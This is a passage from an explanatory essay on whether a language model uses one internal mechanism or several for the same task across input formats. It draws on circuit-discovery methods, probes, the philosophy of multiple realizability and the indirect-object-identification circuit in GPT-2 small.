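# When One Behavior Has Different Internal Mechanisms for Different Input Formats

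## Circuits, probes and the question of one mechanism or several

A language model can receive the same addition problem in different formats, or surface forms, such as "44 + 22 =" and "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". Even if the model answers both correctly, it may not have used the same mechanism, meaning the internal causal process that produces the answer. It may have a single process that handles both digits and words, or it may have learned two processes in training that give the same answer.

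The question matters because researchers usually examine a model with one set of prompts and then describe their findings as the way the model does the task. If the model adds numbers written as words differently from numbers written as digits, even a careful description based on digits will be wrong about words.

At least four things could be happening inside a model that solves both sums:

- The same parts work in the same way. Early parts of the network might turn "44" and "forty-four" into one internal representation of the number, after which a single adding process takes over.
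- The same parts work in different ways. One group of parts could be busy with both sums and yet pass on different signals for each.
- Different parts carry out the same computation, much as two pocket calculators of the same make would.
- The computations themselves differ. The model might work out the sum of the digits column by column and, for the words, recall a sum it met in training.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found noticeably different sets of parts that did the same copying job. They also cite a component that keeps its role in a sentence task but carries different signals depending on the sentence template. Philosophers who discuss multiple realizability ask how far two processes must differ before they count as two mechanisms.

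### What a transformer consists of

The models are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, which it updates layer by layer. This list is called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as a shared channel that every component takes its input from and adds its output to.

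Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between token positions, so that a head working at the equals sign can fetch something from the position of "22". An MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and transforms what is there; it contains thousands of single neurons. If h stands for the stream, one layer does this:

h(after) = h(before) + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

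Each component adds its output to the stream, so the final state is the input plus the sum of those outputs, and one can examine what any single component contributed. A component's activations are the numbers it outputs on a given prompt.

Each component can use the output of every earlier one. Researchers call each such connection an edge. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards. A circuit is a small set of components and edges that reproduces most of the model's behavior on a task when the rest of the model is disabled.

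### Finding a circuit

The search for a circuit starts with paired prompts. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (De Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) pairs "44 + 22 =" with "44 - 22 =". Only the sign differs, and the answer changes from 66 to 22. The choice of second prompt determines which part of the computation the circuit captures. A component with the same activation on both prompts gets no credit, so the circuit leaves out any processing of the first number that is the same under either sign.

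The next method, activation patching, takes three runs of the model. The researcher records activations from a clean run on "44 + 22 =" and a corrupt run on "44 - 22 =", then runs the minus prompt again with one component's activation replaced by its value from the plus prompt. If the model's preference shifts from 22 toward 66, that component carries information that affects the answer. This tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the clean answer, while putting a corrupt activation into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary.

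De Varda and colleagues measure the preference as the log-probability of one answer minus that of the other, rescaled to 0 on the minus prompt and 1 on the plus prompt. They use the model's actual answers, right or wrong, because using the correct answers could lead them to the circuit that would solve the problem instead of the one the model uses. This is a real concern in formats where the model mostly fails. Other researchers overwrite activations with zeros or an average, and Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that these choices can yield different circuits from the same model and task.

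Researchers have suspected for some years that one behavior might have two mechanisms. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) used this kind of intervention on single neurons and concluded that two early models, GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, make verbs agree with their subjects in two ways. The influence of the top neurons kept growing toward the last layers when the verb directly followed its subject, but peaked in the upper-middle layers and then fell when even one word separated them. A third model, XLNet, showed a single pattern. These results are evidence about where in the network the influence sits, which is not enough to tell whether a model uses two computations or one computation that happens in two places.

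Activation patching needs a separate run for every component or edge, which becomes hopeless in a large model. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate. For a component i,

score(i) = (activation on the plus prompt − activation on the minus prompt) × gradient

where the gradient is the rate at which the model's preference responds to a small change in that activation. The method extends this slope in a straight line and reads off what a full replacement would do. Two forward passes and one backward pass through the network then score every component at once.

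The straight-line estimate can give an important edge a score near zero if the preference is flat where one measures the slope but changes sharply further on. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the slope over several blends of the two prompts, a technique called integrated gradients. Five steps are enough. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the plain method's circuits reproduced none of the behavior until they reached 1,000 edges, while the other methods gave a high score to the connection from the input to the first MLP block, which the task depends on.

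Finally, the researcher scores every edge on every prompt pair in a dataset, averages each edge's scores and keeps the highest-scoring edges, either a fixed share such as 1 or 5 percent or as many as it takes to reproduce most of the behavior. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that averaging assumes one mechanism per dataset. If half the prompts depend on one edge and the other half on another, averaging halves each edge's score. Both scores are probably still far higher than those of the thousands of edges that no prompt depends on, so both edges go into the circuit. The procedure returns one circuit however many mechanisms the model uses, and in this example that circuit would not match what the model does on any single prompt.

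### Faithfulness and transfer

One might hope that testing the circuit would expose such a mixture. The usual test is faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that the circuit keeps when everything outside it is disabled. Rai and colleagues define it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the performance measure, in their case the difference between the model's raw scores (logits) for the correct answer and for the answer to the partner prompt. G is the full model, and C is the circuit, with every part outside it disabled. The empty set ∅ is the model with all circuit components disabled too, using activations from the partner prompt. With made-up numbers, if the full model scores 4, the empty circuit −4 and the circuit 2.8, then f = 6.8/8 = 0.85.

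This share can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out components that push against the correct answer and so scores higher than the full model (m(C) > m(G)). Hanna and colleagues argue that such components still belong in the circuit because they are part of what the model does, so they rank edges by the absolute value of their scores. A value below 0 means that the circuit does worse than the empty baseline.

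A circuit's high faithfulness score on a dataset is no evidence that the dataset has one mechanism behind it. Rai and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a dataset that was half addition and half questions about which object is in which box. The circuit from addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the circuit from the box questions alone scored only 0.12 on addition, so the two tasks appear to use different mechanisms. Yet the single circuit from the mixed data scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on the box questions, where the box circuit scored 0.60. Of the mixed-data circuit's edges, 28 percent appeared in both single-task circuits, 15 percent only in the addition circuit and 55 percent only in the box circuit.

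Transfer tests, which take the circuit from one set of prompts and test it on another, did separate the two tasks. The same test works for two formats of one task. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) explain in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* that only the list of edges to keep is transferred. The activations on those edges come from the new prompts, so a circuit from digits can be tested fairly on words. They also caution that scores become very large when the gap between the full model and the baseline is small, because the scores are divided by that gap.

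A circuit for one task may work on a second task even if the second task's circuit does not work on the first. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that the circuit for naming a category ("diamonds, and other" → "gems") scored 0.61 on naming the country of a capital city, while the capital circuit scored only 0.2 on categories. The category circuit was much larger, and a large circuit can succeed on a second task by containing enough of what that task needs. Failure in both directions is therefore better evidence of two mechanisms than failure in one.

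### Overlap and its chance level

The other common comparison is overlap, the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number of parts in at least one of them. It runs from 0 to 1 and is also called the Jaccard index or intersection over union. The values look low if read as percentages of a circuit, so two reference points are useful.

The first is chance, the overlap expected if each of two circuits were a random pick of a fraction p of all parts. A given part would be in both circuits with probability p² and in at least one with probability 2p − p². The ratio gives an expected overlap of about p/(2 − p), which is 0.005 if each circuit contains 1 percent of the parts and 0.026 if each contains 5 percent.

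The second is the share of each circuit that the two have in common. For circuits of equal size with overlap J, this share is 2J/(1 + J). De Varda and colleagues report an average overlap of 0.145 between the digit circuits and the English-word circuits of 13 models, with each circuit containing 1 percent of the units they scored. At that overlap, 25 percent of each circuit is also in the other, compared with 1 percent by chance. Rai and colleagues report a median overlap of 0.45 for pairs of circuits that failed to transfer in either direction between two variants of one task. Each of those circuits contains 5 percent of all edges, and at the median overlap 62 percent of its edges are also in the other circuit, so two circuits can share most of their edges even when neither works for the other's variant.

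Above-chance overlap is also weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits for different tasks often had an edge overlap between 0.05 and 0.15, although chance overlap is at most about 0.01 for circuits of the size they were aiming for (1 to 2 percent of edges). Some edges, such as the one from the input to the first MLP block, are used in almost everything the model does. A fairer baseline for the overlap between two formats of one task is the overlap between that task and an unrelated one.

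Low overlap does not prove that the mechanisms are separate. Kisako and colleagues suggest that a few edges may account for most of the performance on several tasks, and a plain count gives those edges no more weight than the rest. Overlap also shows only which parts are used. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they can tell whether two formats engage the same units but cannot infer what those units compute.

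### Linear probes

A different method tries to read information from the model's activations without changing its processing. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations from prompts with known labels, such as true and false statements. It learns a weight for each number in the activation, multiplies each number by its weight, and adds the results. It then classifies a high total as "true" and a low one as "false". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the method to Alain and Bengio, who in 2017 used such classifiers to measure how well each layer of a network separates the categories of interest.

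Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. De Varda and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B whether the model was about to solve a sum written in digits. It reached 0.93, meaning that it ranked a sum the model would solve above one it would get wrong 93% of the time. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a probe can keep a high AUROC in a new format even if all its outputs have shifted and the old cut-off between "true" and "false" no longer works.

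A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the model's last layer recovered the right answer in 73.9 percent of trials where the model had answered wrongly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. Middle-layer activations influenced the count although a probe could barely read it there, while a probe could read the count well from final-layer activations that no longer influenced the output.

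Finding out what the model uses requires an intervention. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by breaking the model's activations down into 16,384 learned features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly the model's own "True" or "False" answer responded to each. The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. Deleting features that ranked high in both changed 13 to 27 percent of the model's answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe changed 6 percent, and deleting random features changed 1 percent. The probe had therefore picked up some features that the model uses and many that it hardly uses.

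Probes give limited evidence about whether a model uses one mechanism or several. If a probe works on both digits and number words, some information sits in a similar place in both formats, but the model may not use that information to add. If the probe fails on words, the information may still be there in a form that the probe's weights don't pick up.

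## Multiple realizability: when one function has different physical bases

Overlap scores and transfer tests do not settle when two processes count as two mechanisms. Philosophers of mind have debated a version of this question since the 1960s, mostly about brains. They call a function multiply realizable if systems of different physical kinds can perform it, and multiply realized if such systems actually do. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* counts memory as probably multiply realizable and water as not.

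### Pain and money

Some philosophers of the 1950s and 1960s held that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state, much as the temperature of a gas is the average energy of its moving molecules. In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, Putnam (1975) argued that such a theorist would have to find one physical-chemical state that every creature in pain is in, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. Putnam conceded that evolution might have produced such a state, since octopus and mammal eyes evolved separately and ended up with nearly identical structures. But the theory covers every mental state, so it is false if even one, such as hunger, has different physical bases in octopuses and mammals. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that at least one such state would be found.

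Putnam hypothesized that pain is a functional state. A creature can be described by a table that lists, for every combination of internal state and sensory input, the probability of each next state and each movement. The table doesn't specify what the states are made of, so each state is defined only by its place in the table. Putnam added that we recognize hunger or thirst by behavior. Similar behavior in two animals is some reason to expect similar functional organization, but a much weaker reason to expect similar physical details.

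This allows two systems to follow the same table in different materials. They might also share a mental state while following different tables, which Putnam later also argued for and used against the functional theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*. This second possibility matters more for language models. A model handles digits and words on the same hardware, so any difference must lie in which parts it uses or in what they compute.

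Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument from pain to every science other than physics. Suppose economics or psychology has a law that events of kind S₁ bring about events of kind S₂. To reduce it to physics, one needs a physical law connecting two physical kinds, P₁ and P₂, and two "bridge laws" that match the kinds of one science with those of the other:

S₁ → S₂ (the law to be reduced)

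S₁ ⇄ P₁ and S₂ ⇄ P₂ (the bridge laws)

P₁ → P₂ (the physical law)

Fodor's example was Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. It applies to monetary exchanges, which people have made with strings of wampum, with dollar bills and by signing checks. Fodor accepted that each exchange is a physical event. But a physical description that covered all of them would be a long list of unrelated alternatives joined by "or", and no law of physics contains such a list. Many true descriptions don't appear in any law, such as Fodor's example of being moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, which is true of many events but explains nothing about them.

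### Several mechanisms in one individual

These examples compare different species or different kinds of money. A language model that answers in two formats is one system, and its weights stay the same between prompts. The philosophers also considered variation within a single system. Fodor thought it entirely possible that the nervous system of higher organisms achieves one psychological end "by a wide variety of neurological means." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ned Block and Fodor argued in 1972 that theories identifying mental states with physical ones are not abstract enough, since even mousetraps and valve lifters come in physically different versions. Block later made the same argument about variation within one individual over time. If psychologists narrowed their categories until each matched a single neural kind, they would lose most of their generalizations.

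Terence Horgan took the idea furthest in 1993. He suggested that a mental state might have several neural bases in one person, even given the structure of that person's nervous system "at a single moment of his life," but stressed that nobody knew whether this was true. This possibility is the closest philosophical counterpart to one behavior having several mechanisms in a model with fixed weights.

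The usual evidence for variation within one brain is recovery from injury, where a patient loses a capacity and later regains it with the help of other tissue. According to the encyclopedia, a difficulty with this evidence is that the recovered capacity is typically worse than the original. If a patient speaks again but haltingly, the new tissue may not perform quite the same function as the old.

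### Kim's argument from jade

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, granted that mental states have different physical bases. He argued against Fodor that if these bases are as different as Fodor supposed, pain in general is no better a subject for science than jade is.

Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. "Jade is green" is therefore two claims, one about each mineral. If people examined millions of pieces of jade, found every one green, and then discovered that all the pieces were jadeite, their evidence would strongly support the claim about jadeite but have no bearing on the claim about nephrite. The claim about jade in general would not be well tested, even though every piece was a genuine instance of green jade.

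"Jade is green" is not projectible. A generalization is projectible if observing some of its instances gives one reason to expect the same of the next. "All the coins in my pockets are copper" is not projectible, because one has to check every coin to establish it. Kim held that scientific laws must be projectible, since scientists test a finite number of cases and draw conclusions about an unlimited number.

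The same problem arises with diseases. In *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, Block (1996) gives the example of records of 50,000 arthritis patients whom ibuprofen has helped. Each of these patients also belongs to the category "has arthritis or lupus". If that category were projectible, the records would confirm that ibuprofen helps everyone in it, including people with lupus, even though they contain no information about lupus.

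One could object that any category can be split like this. Emeralds, for example, are either African or non-African, yet "emeralds are green" is a good law. Kim replied that the two groups are alike in the ways that matter, so they form a single kind. Jadeite and nephrite, by contrast, differ in microstructure, which determines many of a mineral's other properties. A split is a problem only if the two halves are unlike, and finding that out requires knowing something about both.

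Kim then turned to pain. Let N_h be its physical basis in humans, N_r in reptiles and N_m in imagined Martians. A functionalist such as Putnam says that to be in pain is to have some state that plays the role of pain. If those three are all the states that play the role, Kim argued, then having "some state that plays the role" is the same as having one of the three:

pain = N_h or N_r or N_m

Fodor said that such a list is too mixed to appear in a law. If pain is the same property as the one the list describes, pain is too mixed as well. Experiments might show, for example, that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. That would be true because of how human brains are wired, so it would give no reason to expect the same of Martians, whose brains are wired differently.

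A second version of the argument is based on causal powers instead of evidence. Kim assumed that a scientific kind groups things with similar causal powers, and that each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of its physical basis. Instances with different bases then have different powers and belong to different kinds. Kim concluded that there can be a theory of human pain and a theory of reptilian pain, each explained by its own physiology, but no unified theory of pain. Kim also allowed that one system might contain alternative mechanisms for the same function. The function's physical basis in that system would itself be a list joined by "or".

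The same argument applies to arithmetic in a language model. If the model adds digits and number words by different mechanisms, ten thousand sums in digits don't support conclusions about sums in words, just as a sample of jadeite doesn't support conclusions about nephrite. If it uses one mechanism for both, the sums in digits can support those conclusions, as a sample of African emeralds can for emeralds elsewhere. Testing more sums in digits won't reveal whether the mechanism is shared.

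### Replies to Kim

Fodor answered Kim in 1997 by distinguishing closed lists from open ones, a distinction Block reports and criticizes. Jade's list is closed because only jadeite and nephrite could be jade, while pain's is open because creatures with silicon brains could feel pain, even if none exist. Fodor thought Kim's argument depended on ignoring this difference. Block thought the difference helped Kim, which seems right: if we can learn little about nephrite from samples of jadeite, we can learn even less about an unlimited range of unknown creatures from samples of human pain.

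Block replied that the physical bases of a function are rarely as different as Fodor and Kim both assumed. The laws of nature limit the ways of building something that does a given job. Block called this the Disney Principle, after films in which teacups think and talk. Anything that thinks in the real world needs more structure than a teacup. Within those limits, natural selection, learning and design push different systems toward similar solutions. For instance, children taught fractions by different teachers using different methods often end up with the same understanding.

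Some findings about a function carry over from one physical basis to another, and some don't. Block takes an example of one that does from the psychologist Roger Shepard. An animal that has learned to respond to one stimulus will also respond to similar ones, with a probability that falls exponentially as the stimuli grow less alike. Shepard found this curve in pigeons looking at colors and in people listening to Morse code, and showed that a good engineer would build it into a creature with simple needs. In the Second World War, pilots in unpressurized aircraft felt pain from old dental work done without local anesthetic when air expanded in their sinuses. This finding probably does not carry over to creatures with different nerves, because the effect was not selected for and is an accident of how human nerves are arranged.

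Block concluded that being a kind is relative and comes in degrees. It depends on which properties a category is projectible for, and how strongly. Even jadeite gives a little evidence about nephrite, since there must be limits on what can make a stone look like jade.

Training a language model rewards right answers, whatever process produces them. The same reasoning therefore suggests that findings about what training rewards, such as accuracy on common sums, will carry over from digits to words better than findings about the process, such as which attention head the answer depends on. Findings about circuits concern the process, so they warrant particular caution.

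Elliott Sober questioned the assumption that a more general explanation is a better one. In *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, Sober (1999) divided reductionism into the claim that physics can explain every individual event the other sciences can explain and the claim that it can explain every law of those sciences. Putnam had given the example of a round peg, one inch across, that won't go through a square hole with a one-inch diagonal. The geometric explanation covers pegs of wood, metal and glass. A description of the particles covers only one peg and one board, but it also explains why they are rigid and what happens if the peg crumbles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Sober answered that science seeks depth as well as breadth and that no objective rule ranks one above the other. Sober added that believers in multiple realization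 already assume that lower-level facts fix the higher-level ones. Given that assumption, if physical effects have only physical causes, physics is complete in a way that no other science is.

Temperature is multiply realized, yet scientists regard it as successfully reduced. In a gas, it is the average kinetic energy of the molecules. In a solid, where the molecules can only vibrate in place, it is a somewhat different quantity, and even a vacuum can have a temperature. This fits Kim's idea of separate local theories, but "temperature" remains useful across all of them, so a general category need not lose its value when its explanations are local. Brittleness looks more like jade. Colin Klein pointed out in 2008 that few if any discoveries about brittle steel hold for brittle glass.

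### Doubts that the function is the same

Kim accepted that multiple realization is common. Other critics think that it looks common because philosophers describe functions loosely and mechanisms precisely.

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale made this argument in 1999. They called the level of detail in a description its grain. If "pain" covers any state that makes an animal avoid injury, but any difference between two brains makes their states different in kind, then octopuses and people share pain while having different brain states. These definitions guarantee multiple realization before anyone has examined an animal. Bechtel and Mundale argued that the mismatch disappears when psychological states and brain states are described at the same grain. They also pointed out that neuroscientists study vision in macaques to learn about vision in people, which would make little sense if each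 species saw by a different mechanism.

Whether octopus and mammal eyes have the same function but different mechanisms depends on how finely each is described. Putnam cited the two eyes as virtually identical structures. In 2004, Mark Couch compared octopus and primate eyes and listed differences in their pigments, retinas and ways of focusing, along with resulting differences in reaction time and in the light each eye responds to. The eyes share both a function and a mechanism when described coarsely, but neither when described finely. They have one function and two mechanisms only if the function is described coarsely and the mechanisms finely.

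We can describe what a model does coarsely, as "adds two numbers", or very finely, as a list of the circuit edges it uses. No two prompts produce exactly the same activations, so at the finest level of detail every prompt has its own mechanism.

Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that many physical differences are irrelevant to a thing's function. Two corkscrews that differ only in color are not two realizations of a corkscrew, because color has nothing to do with pulling corks. The same is true of a steel corkscrew and an aluminum one of the same design, since both metals are strong enough. Shapiro drew a dilemma from this: if two things share most of the properties that matter to the function, they are not different realizations of it, and if they share few, then few interesting laws will be true of both. Camera eyes and compound eyes, for example, both let an animal see, but Shapiro called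 a law limited to that fact "numbingly dull."

Rosenberg (2001) responded to the dilemma by objecting that Shapiro had left out natural selection, which he considered the most important source of multiple realization in nature because it favors whatever does the job, regardless of structure. Aizawa (2013) responded by describing compensatory differences. When several properties jointly produce a result, a change in one can offset a change in another, leaving the result exactly the same. If such cases exist, two different mechanisms can have precisely the same function, and Shapiro is wrong to claim that real differences in mechanism always bring differences in function.

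### Polger and Shapiro's four conditions

Shapiro and Thomas Polger turned these doubts into a test in 2012. It compares two things, A and B, as one science classifies them by function and another classifies them by mechanism. A and B are a case of multiple realization only if they meet four conditions:

1. The science of the function puts A and B in the same kind.
2. The science of the mechanism puts them in different kinds.
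3. The features that make the second science separate them are among those that make the first science group them together. The difference must lie in how they do the job.
4. The difference in mechanism is greater than any difference between A and B in how they perform the function.

Two corkscrews of different design can meet these conditions. A waiter's corkscrew pulls the cork with a single lever that rests on the rim of the bottle. A winged corkscrew has a toothed shaft that rises when the user presses down two arms. Both are corkscrews (condition 1), and a mechanical engineer would class them as different devices (condition 2). The lever and the toothed shaft pull out the cork, so the difference lies in how each device does its job (condition 3). If both remove the same corks equally well, no difference in performance corresponds to the difference in design (condition 4).

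According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, camera eyes and compound eyes that use different light-sensitive chemicals are not a true case of multiple realizability. Both detect light with chemicals that react to it, so at a coarse level of description they do the same thing in the same way. The chemicals do differ at a finer level, but so do the ranges of wavelengths they respond to, which means the eyes no longer do quite the same thing. Polger and Shapiro call true cases "differently the same" and these eyes "differently different".

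A similar doubt applies to an experiment on ferrets that looks like a case of one function with two physical bases. Researchers rerouted the visual nerves of ferret embryos to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The animals could see, apparently using auditory cortex, but not as well as normal ferrets. Shapiro argued that the difference between the two groups' brains explains only the difference in their sight.

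Polger and Shapiro concluded that multiple realization is fairly rare by this test. The fourth condition is the hardest to meet with language models, because models often perform better in one format than in another. If a model is accurate on digits but poor on words, different circuits may only reflect that it does not have the same skill in both. The clearest evidence for two mechanisms would come from formats in which the model performs equally well.

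### Degeneracy in biology

Biologists have a related concept called degeneracy. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally used the term in 2001 for the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. They found it at many levels, from the genetic code to the immune system. Degeneracy differs from redundancy, in which a system keeps spare copies of the same part.

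The philosopher Carrie Figdor argued in 2010 that cognitive neuroscientists already use the concept of multiple realization. Brain scans often show activity in different areas in different people performing the same task, or in one person performing it twice. Figdor counted only some of these cases as multiple realization, but thought they were enough to make it a serious empirical hypothesis.

*Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), by Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder, offers more exact evidence from simulations of the nerve circuit that drives part of a crustacean's stomach. The researchers tested more than 20 million versions of the circuit, each with three model neurons, varying the strength of the connections and the electrical properties of the cells. Some versions produced almost indistinguishable rhythms despite very different settings. A different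 setting elsewhere could offset a weak connection and keep the rhythm much the same, which is the kind of compensation that Aizawa described.

These circuits meet Polger and Shapiro's third and fourth conditions well, because the settings produce the rhythm and the rhythms hardly differ. The second condition is harder to judge. All the versions have the same three types of cell, so they count as one mechanism with different settings if we classify circuits by their wiring diagram, but as many mechanisms if we classify them by the strength of each connection. Researchers who compare circuits in a language model face the same choice, and the different circuits they find may also compute the same thing.

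### Digits and number words in the human brain

People also read numbers in more than one format, and psychologists disagree about whether "8" and "eight" lead to the same representation. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene has long defended the influential view that both activate one abstract code for quantity in the parietal lobes, toward the upper back of the brain. In *Numerical representation in the parietal lobes* (2009), Roi Cohen Kadosh and Vincent Walsh argued instead that the brain represents numbers mainly in a non-abstract way, with different groups of neurons for different formats.

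Much of their argument was that the evidence did not establish a common code for digits and number words. The two formats activate overlapping areas in brain scans, but each point in a scan covers many thousands of neurons, so two separate groups could lie side by side within it. Behavioral experiments that find no difference between the formats are also weak evidence, since they may have been too insensitive to detect one.

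The journal printed the article with replies from other researchers. Dehaene answered with priming experiments, in which a number shown too briefly for people to notice still affects how fast they respond to the next number. The effect carries over from one format to the other, which is hard to explain if the two are processed entirely separately. Dehaene accepted that the format can affect how quickly and precisely people reach the common code, so a difference in speed or accuracy between digits and words is compatible with both views. Priming is better evidence because it tests whether processing one format affects processing the other. Transfer tests and activation patching can test for something similar in a language model, with finer resolution than a brain scan.

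### Studying a function apart from its basis

McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, argue that even if one function can have many physical bases, it does not follow that researchers can study the function and ignore the bases. They accept that multiple realizability supports ontological autonomy, the claim that psychological kinds are not identical to physical kinds. But they reject the inference from multiple realizability to methodological autonomy, the claim that researchers can and must study the mind independently of the brain, or of whatever else it runs on.

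Their example is chess, which people can play with wooden pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a computer. No physical property makes something a pawn. A student of strategy can ignore what the pieces are made of, but only because the student already knows the rules. Someone who has to work out the rules by watching would learn a lot from the pieces. For example, eight pieces of the same size and shape in the front row probably move the same way. That clue from the wooden set is still useful, even though coconuts might not offer it.

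The distinction undermines arguments on both sides of the older debate. In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn dismissed neural networks as at best "mere implementations" of the symbolic processes that psychologists study, and therefore irrelevant to psychology. McGrath and Russin reply that how a network implements a process can lead researchers to revise their account of that process. Theorists have never fully specified what they mean by terms such as "executive function", so a working system can supply details missing from the theory. On the other side, Bechtel and Mundale argued that multiple realization must be false because brain research has taught psychologists a great deal. Their argument also fails if a function can have several physical bases and each of them can be informative.

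McGrath and Russin doubt that Bechtel and Mundale's choice of grain can rescue the identity of mental states with brain states. If brain areas were described so coarsely that any part of an artificial network that does what the prefrontal cortex does counted as a prefrontal cortex, they would be defined by function alone and would themselves be multiply realizable. McGrath and Russin regard deep networks as the most plausible artificial examples so far of human mental capacities with a different physical basis, but leave it to further work to show that any particular network qualifies.

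On their account, a physical basis is informative only if researchers can interpret it in terms of what it does. Addition is like chess for someone who knows the rules, since nobody needs to study a circuit to learn what 44 plus 22 is. But researchers don't know in advance what procedure a model uses to get the answer, and they have to look inside the model to find out.

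## Case: naming the recipient in a sentence

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Mary is the recipient, or indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified the circuit of attention heads that GPT-2 small uses for it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes this circuit as the most studied one in any language model. Two later studies examined what happens when the format changes and reached conclusions that sound incompatible. One found that the model reuses every component of the circuit, and the other found that the model has no single circuit for the task.

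### The original circuit

Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. In every sentence, one person gives or says something to another, and either the giver or the recipient can be named first. GPT-2 small gave the recipient's name a higher raw score (logit) than the giver's in 99.3 percent of 100,000 sentences. The difference between the two logits averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

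Three steps are enough to solve the task:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

Wang and colleagues argued that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out these steps. They sorted the heads into seven types:

| Type of head | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position |
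| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that copy to detect the repetition by a second route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Bring the result to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" (S stands for the subject, John) |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
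| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over if the name movers are disabled |

They found these heads by working backward from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one head sends to particular later components without changing its other effects. The replacement values came from sentences with three unrelated names, none repeated. The S-inhibition heads passed on two signals, the giver's name and the position of its first mention, so part of what they send depends on which name comes first. The position had the greater effect.

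To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of every head outside it with their averages over the sentences containing three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87 percent of the model's logit difference. They computed the averages separately for each template, so a replaced head still supplied its average output for that wording. The circuit can therefore leave out processing that depends only on the wording.

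Wang and colleagues knew that their account was incomplete. When they disabled all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because the backup heads took over. They also searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. In the worst case they found, the two logit differences were 3.09 apart, or 87 percent of the model's original logit difference.

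### Repeating the recipient's name

The three-step procedure should fail if both names occur twice, because the second step then removes both. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent on ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, the error rate was only 0.4 percent, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. The procedure cannot explain why the model was still right about three times out of four when both names were repeated.

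Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit itself on such sentences. In one format they added "Mary was happy", so that the recipient's name appeared twice, and in another they added a further sentence so that it appeared three times. They measured faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, without subtracting a baseline:

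| Mentions of the recipient | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit did well on the sentences that should have defeated it, and much better than the model it came from. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way they had disabled the rest of the model:

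1. In the original sentences only the giver's name occurs twice. The circuit therefore contains paths from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but no such paths from a second "Mary".
2. Testing the circuit means replacing the signals on all other paths with averages. In the new sentences, this erases the information that "Mary" also occurs twice.
3. In the full model, duplicate token head 3.0 (head 0 in layer 3, counting from zero) attends about equally to the two repeated names. In the circuit it favors "John".
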